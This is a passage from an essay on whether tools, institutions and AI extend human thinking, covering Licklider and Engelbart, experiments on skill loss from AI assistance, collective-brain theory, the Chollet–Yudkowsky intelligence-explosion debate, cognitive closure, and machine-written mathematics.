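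Long before personal computers, two Americans tried to work out what such artefacts could do for professional thinking. One was J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing. In the spring and summer of 1957, he recorded how he spent his working hours. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for information, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the results into comparable form, then took a few seconds to see what they meant. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would take.

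This was one man observing himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. If his figure is right, even a computer that did the 85 per cent instantly would have made him only about 6.7 times as fast, because the remaining 15 per cent would still have taken him as long as before. To go any faster, he would have had to hand over some of the thinking as well.

Licklider wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. He contrasted this with automated systems that could be called "humanly extended machines", where the remaining operators did only what engineers had failed to automate. He did not think the partnership would last for ever, because he expected machines to eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He guessed that people would work closely with computers for 15 years before then, though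 he said it might be 10 or 500. P2 has no such end date, so Licklider supports its account of what tools do for people but not its confidence that this will continue.

Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, proposed in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) to treat a trained person, together with their artefacts, language and methods, as a single system that engineers could redesign. He did not expect to raise anyone's native intelligence, but he expected the whole system to be more intelligent than the person alone. In that sense, he wrote, the development of artificial intelligence "has been going on for centuries". Narayanan and Kapoor's P2 is very close to this view.

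Engelbart's group tied a pencil to a brick to see how a worse tool would affect writing. Typing a short sentence took 7 seconds and writing it by hand took 20. With the brick attached, handwriting of ordinary size took 65 seconds, and larger, looser writing took 42. Engelbart suggested that a civilisation whose pencils had always been this heavy would have kept different records, attempted less careful reasoning and ended up with different concepts. The test shows only that an awkward tool slows writing, and he claimed no more than "a little intuitive substantiation" for these wider effects.

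More usefully, he observed that improving one small skill can alter larger ones. He described an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages from old drafts. Because rearranging text would be easy, a writer could put down thoughts in any order, sort them out later, and so manage a more complicated argument. People who use word processors now work this way. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019), in *The end of science*, similarly describe the stock of mind-extending devices as open-ended because people can combine them.

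### Extension and delegation

In Engelbart's examples the writer still does the writing, but other tools take over more of the work. A tool extends a person's ability if it lets them do more while they still direct and correct the work. A person delegates when they hand over a task and do not follow it step by step. Licklider delegated when he had an assistant plot his graphs, and this worked well because he knew what a graph of speech data should look like.

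To judge whether a particular use of a tool extends the user's mind, it helps to ask whether the user can detect and correct the tool's errors, and what the user can still do when the tool is taken away.

A pocket calculator does well on the first test for anyone who can estimate. Nearly all errors are typing mistakes, and a rough estimate can catch them. Someone who wants 4,738 times 6,295 but leaves off the last 5 will see 2,980,202, and can notice that 5,000 times 6,000 is about ten times as much. Calculators also did better on the second test than many teachers feared. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their skill with pencil and paper. The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Children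 around that age are still learning the procedures that the calculator replaces.

Satellite navigation is harder to check, because a driver soon notices a closed road but not a route that is ten minutes longer than necessary. A driver who loses it may have little idea how to get around, because following instructions doesn't require learning the layout of the town. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those with more lifetime experience of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When 13 of them were retested three years later, those who had used it more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory, though 13 people are too few to settle the matter.

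Whether a language model extends a person's mind depends mostly on who is using it and what for. A lawyer who asks one to shorten her own letter can see at once if it has changed the meaning. If she asks about the tax law of a country she has never worked in, a wrong answer will probably read as smoothly as a right one, and checking it properly would require knowledge she doesn't have. She can look up a statute the model cites or ask a colleague, but then she is relying on another tool or person to detect the error.

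The first test also conflicts with the conditions that make Otto's notebook a good candidate for being part of his mind. Otto trusts his notebook automatically, so he would walk to the wrong street if someone altered an address in it. Sterelny has argued that people need to be on their guard with information that others can tamper with. A user who accepted everything a language model produced would meet the condition of automatic trust, but would be very badly placed to control the model. The model's answers would still not be the user's beliefs in the way that Otto's addresses are his, because the user has never accepted most of them before.

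Clark is nonetheless optimistic about these systems. His *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems from brains and whatever else is available, so a new tool is not in itself a reason to expect old abilities to decline. One of his examples is the board game Go, in which human players began making more novel moves after programs surpassed them. He acknowledged to New Scientist that handing over mental work can lead people to hand over more of it, and that people who rely on online services are vulnerable to power cuts.

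Clark and Chalmers answered the worry about removal by arguing that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed, and noted that the brain itself is unavailable during sleep. This is a fair reply about whether a calculator belongs to someone's everyday abilities, but a weaker one about control, because the knowledge a person has without the tool is often what they would use to notice its mistakes.

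### Skill after the AI is taken away

Several experiments have measured what people can do after working with AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Over four sessions, the pupils practised mathematics with only books and notes, with a chat assistant based on the language model GPT-4, or with a version of that assistant that used teachers' guidance to give hints and withhold full answers. They then sat an exam without any of these aids. During practice, pupils with the plain assistant scored 48 per cent better than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent better. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain assistant did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the tutoring version did about the same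 as those without AI.

Programmers learning on the job showed a similar loss. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

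The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a fairly large effect of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the difference as 17 per cent. The group with AI finished only slightly sooner, and the difference could easily have been chance, although everyone in that group completed the second task and four people in the other group did not. The gap in scores was largest on questions that asked people to find faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This result is a problem for anyone who hopes that programmers will supervise AI-written code, since they would need to find its faults.

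From recordings of the participants' screens, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
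| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI. So the assistant did not stop them from learning, but apart from the two people in the top row, there is little sign that anyone learned more with it than they would have alone. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the more capable or curious may have asked better questions. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because the pupils did not choose their assistant.

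*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews later trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered unaided performance afterward by about 0.42 standard deviations. Most of the loss was among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The review also describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

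The clearest positive result comes from Contractor and Reyes, whose *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave some students access to AI during a study session and then tested everybody without it. The session alone raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. When students who broke the rules during the first test were excluded, the gain from AI was still between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations. A smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that the gain was concentrated among students who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gain once they no longer had access. These students were trying to learn, whereas Shen and Tamkin had told the programmers in their study to finish as fast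 as they could, which may explain part of the difference in results.

People can also misjudge what they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI may not have caused the gap. Even so, a teacher or manager who saw only the second-phase scores of those who used AI would have overestimated how well they would do without it.

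All of these studies concern people who were still learning. The best-known evidence on whether experienced workers lose skills they already have comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The 19 doctors were experienced, so this looks like the loss of an established skill. But the researchers did not assign anyone at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. The fall is surprisingly large for so short a time, so the study needs repeating elsewhere.

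Except in the endoscopy study, the losses and gains described so far come from hours of use, or weeks at most. They also come mainly from chat assistants, where a person has to work out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect greater losses with AI agents, which leave the person less to do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without enforced limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs in their practice records that AI was replacing practice. Among ordinary users, stronger signs went with slower growth in skill. There was no such link among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI, and for newer entrants to one of these contests, an increase in the signs went with better results without AI. Perhaps the contests select people who use AI in addition to practising,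 since people who used it to avoid practice would struggle to qualify.

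## What institutions and inherited knowledge add

When someone loses a skill because a machine does the work, other people usually still have it. Everyone depends on other people's skills, and hardly anybody could make even a pencil from raw materials. P1 includes such shared knowledge in human ability, so it covers what a company, a profession or a scientific field can do, as well as one equipped person. But working together takes time and effort, and tends to take more of both as the group grows and as there is more to learn.

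### How groups know more than their members

Dividing work lets each person get good at a small part of it. In the pin factory Adam Smith describes in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), ten workers who split the job made about 48,000 pins a day between them. Smith doubted that any of them could have made twenty a day alone.

Other people also catch mistakes. If three reviewers each independently miss a particular error one time in five, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred. The gain is smaller when the reviewers share the same training, because they tend to overlook the same things.

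Written records let people learn from others they will never meet, including the dead. In a year, a student can learn calculus that took mathematicians nearly two centuries to develop and make rigorous. Researchers call a culture cumulative when people repeatedly modify what they inherit, making it more complex or more efficient. *Eureka!* uses the common comparison with a ratchet, because each generation starts where the last one stopped. The resulting knowledge may be more than any one person holds. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* discusses cases in which individuals across a population or over time hold different parts of it, and new ideas come from combining those parts.

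### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the behavioural scientist Michael Muthukrishna argue in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016) that inventions come from whole populations of people who learn from each other, and do not depend on any particular genius. They call this the collective brain hypothesis. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three things that affect how fast a population innovates: how many others people can learn from, how accurately they pass things on, and how varied their ideas are. On this account, most large advances come from luck or from recombining existing ideas, and people can improve a technique without understanding why it works.

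Henrich had earlier given a mathematical reason why numbers might matter. In his 2004 model, everyone in a generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better, and a larger population has more chances of producing one of those. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the copies vary. When Δz is negative, the skill decays. Setting it to zero gives the smallest population that can keep the skill, which is e raised to the power α/β − 0.577. For a skill with α/β = 7, that is about 620 people. For a harder one with α/β = 8, it is about 1,670.

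Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Bone tools later disappear from the island's archaeological record, and he argued that the isolated population of a few thousand was too small to sustain the more difficult skills.

An experiment supports the theory's claim about learning from several people. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2013), in *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity*, asked volunteers to reproduce a picture with image-editing software, then pass their result and written advice to the next "generation". After ten generations, people who could learn from five predecessors did much better than people who could learn from one. Outside the laboratory, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding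 groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex tools.

The link with population size is less secure than these results suggest. Collard and colleagues acknowledge that earlier tests conflicted, and Mark Collard later co-wrote a paper called *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (Vaesen et al., 2016). Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes reran models of this kind using Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, which concerns how a thing's parts interact, and found that population size mattered much less.

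Population size can also be misleading, because a large population may behave like a small one if everyone copies the same teacher, as *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows. Causation can run from tools to population size too, since better tools feed more people. The model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* includes both effects, as well as the new inventions that appear when separate groups meet and combine their knowledge. These complications don't undermine P1, which requires only that people who learn from others can do more than people who can't learn from others.

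### Coordination and group performance

In a group of *n* people, the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other is

n(n − 1)/2

so 10 people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. Organisations avoid most of this by splitting up. If the hundred work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 495 pairs, a tenth as many. The price is that everything one team needs to know about another has to pass through two leaders, who may be busy or may leave something out.

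A 1999 chess game shows both how much organisation can add and where it can fail. Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. He won after 62 moves and four months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the game in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, presumably because people can convey so little to each other through speech.

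The World Team came close to a draw. Four young experts recommended moves, and one of them, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, kept a running record of everybody's analysis. Her suggestion won every vote from the 10th move to the 50th, and later computer analysis showed that the position at move 50 was a draw with best play. The losing mistake came on move 54, when the voters again followed Krush, although the other three experts had suggested moves that would have held the draw. Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other, and admitted afterwards that he had been reading the team's forum. Most of the voters could never have come that close on their own. But they played well largely because they deferred to one good analyst, which also led them to repeat her mistake.

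Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 192 small groups a range of tasks and found that groups that did well at one tended to do well at the rest. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a single factor accounted for 43 to 44 per cent of the variation in scores. Groups whose members read others' emotions well and took equal turns in conversation scored higher on this factor, which had little to do with members' average intelligence.

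Woolley and her associates had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt had partly or wholly failed, according to *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021). The paper pooled data from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other group tasks. *High-performing teams* notes that one independent team, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, attributed about 80 per cent of the differences between groups to members' IQ. Woolley's team also compared groups with each other, so its results don't show whether a group beats its best member.

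Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested that directly in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*. People assigned imaginary students to rooms to get the highest total score, subject to rules such as keeping two students apart. Some worked alone and others in groups of three that communicated by text chat. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones. Almaatouq's explanation, reported by MIT Sloan (2021), is that the burden of working in a team stays about the same while the benefit of splitting up the problem grows with its complexity. However, the advantage was in speed, and *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, from CSSLab at Penn, notes that the quality of the groups' solutions fell as the tasks became harder.

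Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, used the same kind of puzzle but let group members see and hear each other online. Groups did better than individuals on simple puzzles and worse on complex ones, the opposite of the earlier finding. The study had 85 participants instead of the planned 152, leaving only seven groups per difficulty level, so it is weak evidence against that finding. Still, it suggests that how people communicate can determine whether working in a group helps.

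It also matters whether someone with the right answer can prove it to the others. *The more the merrier?* found that larger groups might not be preferable on complex problems where the right answer is hard to prove. A mathematician can show colleagues a proof, but a manager who correctly expects a product to fail may be unable to persuade the board.

### The burden of knowledge

Inheriting knowledge takes time as well. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. The more earlier generations have discovered, the longer a newcomer has to study before adding anything. People can respond by learning for longer or by specialising, and specialists need to work in larger teams. In a 2009 study of US patents, Jones found that each decade, inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the size of their teams by about 17 per cent. When a team grows from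 five people to seven, the number of pairs who may need to coordinate rises from 10 to 21.

Jones also found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. Some of that delay may come from how universities award degrees and jobs rather than from the amount there is to learn.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the effect on output in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from a simple identity:

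economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

In the United States, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Economic growth from better methods, rather than from more labour or capital, therefore fell to a little over half its earlier rate (23/41). Similarly, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years or so takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

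These figures treat a constant percentage gain as constant output. Doubling the transistors on a modern chip adds far more transistors than it did in 1971, so the figures don't mean that researchers have become 18 times less capable. They do show that steady exponential progress has required a rapidly growing research workforce. AI systems might be able to sustain that growth indefinitely, which human populations can't.

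### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet used several of these ideas in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In an intelligence explosion, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until the systems are far more capable than people. I. J. Good described this process in the 1960s, and the philosopher David Thorstad lists David Chalmers, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have since defended similar ideas.

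Chollet's main objection is that a brain does little by itself. Someone born 10,000 years ago with the potential of a great scientist would have had no writing, few words and little to learn from. People with exceptionally high IQs today don't have exceptional power over the world. Most human intelligence, he argues, lies outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", their word for a wider ability to solve problems using things such as technology. Chollet infers that no single mind could design a mind better than itself, because no single person could. He expects civilisation, which produced today's AI, to go on improving it at roughly the present pace, because slower parts of the process will hold back any part that speeds up.

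In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky asks why the same argument doesn't also prove that people cannot do much more than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest has not built a rocket. He argues that Einstein's brain was much like anyone else's, so the limited power of clever people is weak evidence about what a mind a hundred times larger, or a million times faster, could do. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days without any record of human games and surpassed everything people had learned over centuries.

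The Go example is strong evidence against the claim that a system can never outdo an accumulated human tradition, but it is a weaker guide to science. A Go program has the exact rules and can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner, while a researcher testing a drug has to wait to see whether patients get better.

Yudkowsky partly allows for such delays. He guesses that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster, while computers stayed at their ordinary speed, might make progress 50 times faster instead of a thousand. This implies that about 2 per cent of the work would still take as long as before. He and Chollet disagree mostly about how large that share is, and neither measured it.

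Another objection to Chollet, which has become more important since 2017, is that AI systems inherit much of the civilisation he says a mind needs. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so these systems do not begin like a child raised in the jungle. Yudkowsky had already remarked that every new person has to start learning from scratch, whereas software can be copied. The burden of knowledge is much lighter for AI systems because a developer can train a model once and run many copies of it.

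People don't write down everything they know. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories that tried to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. AI systems can also have trouble using each other's knowledge. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of AI agents on exercises such as ranking the items most useful for survival on the Moon. The teams matched or beat their average member, but not their best one. These agents exchanged messages, much as people do, so the result may not apply to systems that share what they learn by copying it directly.

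Chollet was therefore right about how much people depend on inherited knowledge, but his conclusion doesn't follow for a machine trained on most of the same knowledge. P1 has the same weakness. If human ability lies mainly in records and institutions, other systems can use the records too, though the institutions may be harder to copy.

### The pace of institutions

Institutions change slowly even when a better method is available. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, the economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Factory owners had buildings designed around one large steam engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large motor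 gained them little. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the floor, which many owners put off until the old plant wore out.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, as electrification did, which would give people time to adapt. Software spreads more easily than motors because most firms already have computers, but firms may still need to reorganise work and retrain staff. Training takes years in some professions. An American doctor, for example, usually spends at least eleven years in education and training after leaving school.

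Lawmaking is slow too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and the final text has rules on general-purpose AI models that the original proposal lacked. Slow lawmaking uses up some of the time that slow adoption gives people to notice problems with AI.

Emergencies can shorten these delays. Vaccines had usually taken years to develop, but in January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Britain's medicines regulator authorised a vaccine that December. Companies ran stages of the work in parallel, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work. The vaccine also drew on decades of earlier research, and the regulator already had staff who could assess the trials.

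## Whether anything lies beyond human understanding

Tools and institutions have greatly extended human ability, but there may be a limit to how far they can extend it. If some truths are beyond human understanding no matter what help people have, a machine that could understand them would have an advantage that no tool could remove. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would then be a real possibility, and P1 would hold only up to that limit.

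### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that thing. Dogs, for example, are closed to prime numbers, however long anyone trains them. McGinn thinks people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. In his view, people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding laws that relate the parts. He argues that this fails for consciousness, because conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in the way a cell is a combination of molecules. The explanation could be an ordinary fact about nature and still be beyond human understanding.

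The linguist Noam Chomsky applies the idea to science in general. He thinks people have a "science-forming faculty", a set of evolved mental abilities that suits some questions and not others. He calls the questions it can deal with "problems" and the rest "mysteries". He gives the example of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered fork. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that evolution gives us reason to expect such limits, because our ancestors did not need to understand the whole universe to survive, so natural selection would not have favored a brain that could.

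Jerry Fodor argued, without relying on evolution, that every finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". AI systems are also finite, so if Fodor was right, there are things they cannot represent either, though perhaps different ones.

### Kinds of limit

Boudry and colleagues reply that these arguments conflate several limits, such as being unable to form an accurate theory and being unable to find it intuitive. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one, but anyone can count its corners. Each corner of a square has two coordinates that are either 0 or 1, and each corner of a cube has three. Each corner of a tesseract has four, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so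 there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. McGinn says that the correct theory of consciousness is inaccessible, but Boudry and colleagues point out that much of his evidence is how confused people feel when they think about it. People also feel confused about tesseracts, even though they can work out their properties.

They also object that the argument for closure considers only a single, unaided brain. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that detect it. No scientist could model the climate in their head, and probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was found, although the physicists together do. In a related paper, *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) distinguishes the ways people can represent the world from the facts they can represent. Alien scientists might describe nature in a form that people could never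 read, but people could still describe the same facts in their own way.

Boudry and colleagues think that any limit on science will probably be soft. They compare it to a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall that stops progress altogether. They accept that a time may come when nobody can make intuitive sense of some theories.

Quantum mechanics is their main test case, because physicists find it so strange and yet use it to make extremely accurate predictions. The theory gives each outcome an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex, and the square of its size is the probability. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of size ½. Either route alone gives a probability of ¼. The amplitudes add before they are squared, so the two routes together give a probability of (½ + ½)² = 1 if the amplitudes have the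 same sign and (½ − ½)² = 0 if they have opposite signs, not the ½ that common sense expects.

Students of quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics at first. With experience, physicists come to sense that an answer is wrong before working it out, partly by comparing quantum states with ordinary waves. These comparisons are imperfect, and even experienced physicists may never have a complete picture, but their understanding improves.

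### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would bring people closer to solving it. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and deciding that humans, a species adapted to slow-moving, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

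This demand is fair to McGinn, who names a particular problem and says that people will never solve it. To know that, he would need a good deal of knowledge about consciousness, which he says nobody can have. The demand is less fair to Fodor, who claims only that some unthinkable thoughts exist and does not have to identify one. No argument could rule out every future invention, so nobody could meet the demand even if closure were true.

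The historical record is also a biased sample, because it contains only questions that people managed to ask. If there were a truth that nobody could ask about, the record would not show people's failure to find it. Boudry and colleagues' more modest conclusion, that it is too early to announce a limit, seems right, but they have not shown that there is no limit.

Their reply also raises a difficulty for P2 that they do not discuss. If mind-extending tools include AI, a machine could give people a theory that is accurate in that it makes correct predictions, without anyone knowing why it works. Closure would then be technically false, but people would be relying on a theory they could not check by reasoning.

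### Following a computation by hand

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more ambitious argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). It starts from Alan Turing's discovery in 1936 that a single machine, with the right program and enough memory and time, can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Turing had modelled his machine on a person working with pencil and paper.

- A person with a pen, enough paper and enough time can carry out every step of any program.
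- An AI system is a program running on a computer.
- A person could therefore carry out every step that an AI system does, so the only differences are in speed and memory, and tools can supply both.

Doing a language model's calculations by hand could take a person tens of thousands of years for a single token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and many models use only some of them, the active parameters, for each token. If a model has 49 billion active parameters, and each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, a token requires about 98 billion operations. At ten seconds each, these would take 980 billion seconds, or about 31,000 years. Someone who worked without sleep for eighty years would complete about a quarter of one per cent of them.

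In principle, if all eight billion people on Earth shared the work and nobody had to wait for anyone else's result, each would do about twelve operations and they would produce the token in two minutes, but they still wouldn't know what it meant. In Anatoly Dneprov's story *The Game* (1961), a stadium full of mathematicians pass numbers to one another according to simple rules, and learn afterwards that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them speaks.

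Someone who understands a result can explain why it came out as it did, predict what would change it, and notice if it is wrong. Following the steps that produce the result gives none of these abilities. For example, a child can do long division for years without knowing why the method works.

Deutsch distinguishes understanding a calculation from doing its arithmetic, and he claims separately that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could explain. In practice, a person would understand a calculation by studying it and describing it in larger units, as a programmer describes a million machine instructions as "sorting the list". That often works, but Turing's result doesn't guarantee that every calculation has a description short enough for a person to follow. Universality therefore supports the claim that people have no hard limit on what they can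 compute, but it doesn't settle whether they have one on what they can understand.

### A dog's mind at high speed

If minds differ only in speed and memory, a slow mind given enough time should reach whatever a fast one does. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a mind much better than a human one might differ from it in more than speed. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The dog would run through its own kinds of thought sooner without gaining new ones.

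The example works against people only if some possible machine's understanding would exceed theirs in the way theirs exceeds a dog's. Boudry and colleagues suggest that it may not, because other animals may be like adding machines, while people, with language and mathematics, may be like universal computers. An adding machine can only add, however fast it runs, but a universal computer can run any program that fits in its memory. If people are like universal computers in this respect, extra speed would help them far more than it would help a dog.

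*How Smart Are Humans?*, a blog post labelled as speculation, places a similar threshold at language. If people are only somewhat cleverer than other primates, and owe most of their greater achievements to the cumulative culture that language makes possible, then a species would make this leap only once. AI could not repeat it for another gain of the same size. The post concludes that the result might be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The evidence is thin, because the few known children who grew up without language had also suffered severe neglect.

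Readers of the post objected that human language may be a poor version of whatever made the difference, since AI systems can pass on what they know by copying. One reader argued that a genius running ten thousand times faster, on ten thousand sets of hardware, would amount to a god in any case. The post's defence was that the source of the advantage still matters, because if it comes from computing power, memory and the number of copies, people can limit those and stop copies from working together freely.

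A bolder claim from 2026 is that the "super" in superintelligence refers only to better equipment. On this view, AI systems think in the same basic ways as people, but with more speed, memory, and copies. Experts can explain anything to a willing learner with enough time, so a result that nobody could ever explain to people would not count as intelligent.

A fixed set of basic operations does not limit what can be built from them. An engineer can build every computer program from enough copies of a single logical operation, "not both". Requiring that results be explainable settles the question by definition, because nothing that people could not follow would then count as intelligent. A willing learner may also need more time than anyone has. The hand calculation would take 31,000 years, so people could not check the answer that way even if they were capable of every kind of thought it requires.

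### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People might still learn ideas from a stronger machine without following all its steps. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside the program for ideas that chess players did not already have.

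Researchers searched the internal activity of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They then discarded patterns that showed up in human games and any that another program could not learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining patterns, studied the moves AlphaZero had chosen, and then tried new positions of the same types. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

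The result shows that some knowledge beyond the human tradition is within human reach, as Boudry and colleagues would predict. Four players are too few to show how large the gain usually is. The selection also favoured success, because the researchers discarded ideas that one program could not pass on to another. The study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's strength lies in ideas like those. The players also only had to solve more of the chosen positions, not match AlphaZero's strength.

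### Machine-written mathematics

Mathematics provides a larger test, because mathematicians can often check that a proof is correct before they understand it. They use proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. If a proof passes, the formal statement it proves is true, barring a fault in the kernel. A person still has to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians wanted to prove.

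On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of problems out of about 4,000 attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed four days after the release that the formal statements matched the original problems.

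OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised fourteen more, as Liu records in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). An AI proof-checker that Liu helped to develop found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints listed in the notes. Errors are also common in new mathematics by people, but people do not usually publish several hundred papers in a day.

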